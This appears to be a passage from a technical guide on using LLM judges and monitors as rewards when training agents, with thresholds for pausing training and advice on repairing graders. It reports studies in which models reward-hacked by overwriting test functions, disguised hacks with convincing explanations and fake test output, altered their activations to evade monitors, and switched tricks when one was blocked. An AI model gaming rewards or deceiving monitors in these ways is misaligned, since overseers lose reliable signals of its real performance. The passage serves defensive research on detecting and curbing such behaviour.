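Fresh audits are still needed from time to time, because the held-back tasks may not produce every new kind of failure. They should again include rejections, because auditing acceptances alone can make a judge appear to improve when it is getting worse. Suppose the agent starts with a success rate of 10% and the judge has a recall of 80% and an α of 5%, for a precision of 64%. Later, the agent succeeds on 60% of attempts, but its failures have become so convincing that α is 30%. With recall unchanged, precision has risen to 80%.

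### Penalising suspected reward hacking

A team might add a monitor, a second model that looks for signs of reward hacking, and take away reward when it finds them. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. In their main experiment, the model could pass coding problems by overwriting the function that ran its tests. They trained it ten times under each condition.

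Most runs still ended in reward hacking when a judge model applied simple penalties. The trained model learned to make its hacks look legitimate. It added explanations after the code in 5% of hacks without a monitor and 29% with one, and it printed labeled test results in 5% without a monitor and 21% with one. Monitors that read the model's internal activations failed too. The model first exploited mistakes these monitors already made, then changed its activations in ways that lowered the monitors' scores.

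Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made random mistakes. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. With the 90% version, a hack earned an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25. The model could learn to mislead a real monitor by adding a convincing explanation, but it couldn't learn to cause random errors.

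More capable judges lost less accuracy during training, although letting a judge reason first improved one model and made another worse. A monitor trained on hacks from three earlier runs suppressed hacking in new ones, but the model still learned to lower the monitor's scores. Frequent or heavy penalties suppressed more hacking but also led to more evasion. Including easier problems reduced hacking with or without a monitor, which fits Lyu and colleagues' finding about hard problems.

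The experiments covered code, medical chat and short biographies, where the monitor reads text that the model wrote. A team can hide an interface agent's closing message from the judge, which removes one way for the agent to persuade the judge. But the agent still controls much of what appears on the screen, and Li and colleagues warn that it could find screens that exploit a judge's weaknesses. It is therefore safest to use the held-back scripts only as an alarm, because the agent can learn to satisfy them too once their verdicts affect the reward.

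### When to stop and how to repair the grader

It is easier to stop a run if the team has agreed on the conditions before the reward starts to rise. For the plan above, it might pause training if any of these happens:

- The judged success rate has risen at least eight points more than the scripted rate, at two evaluations in a row. SeekJudge's unconfirmed rise of 4.2 points would pass, and CUAJudge's 25.0 would not.
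- The scripted rate falls while the judged rate rises.
- The judge begins to accept attempts at impossible tasks.
- A new audit finds that α has doubled.

The eight-point threshold allows for sampling error in both evaluations. With only 64 attempts, it would cause too many false alarms.

After stopping the run, the team restores the last version of the agent from before the gap opened. It then sorts the false acceptances by type and repairs the grader. Fixing one loophole is unlikely to be enough. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one trick with a rule, and each time the model used a different one. Recalculating exposure without the blocked trick predicted the new trick in three of the four runs.

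Rewriting a judge's prompt may not help much. Over four rounds, Wahi tightened the instructions for a judge that scored code quality from 1 to 5, but its agreement with the reference scores fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Asking for the explanation before the score then raised agreement to 51.9%. That is encouraging for such a simple change, but it means the judge matched the reference on only five more of the 54 code directories.

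A multi-stage judge may need a stronger model in only one role. Li and colleagues replaced the small model in OS-Themis's Verifier, which checks each milestone, with a much larger one. Precision rose from 86.3% to 88.9% and recall from 69.4% to 74.1%. Upgrading the Reviewer instead raised precision to 89.1% but lowered recall to 66.4%.

Testing a repaired judge requires attempts that weren't used in the repair. Wahi had tuned the code-quality judge on 15 directories, where it matched the reference scores 80% of the time, but the same prompt matched only 51.9% of the time on all 54. If the 15 were part of that larger set, the judge matched about 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of the drop may come from the labels, since engineers scored the first 15 and a model tuned to their scores labelled the rest. A team repairing a judge for shopping tasks should therefore set aside some human-labelled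 attempts until the repair is finished, including some from shops it didn't use for tuning.
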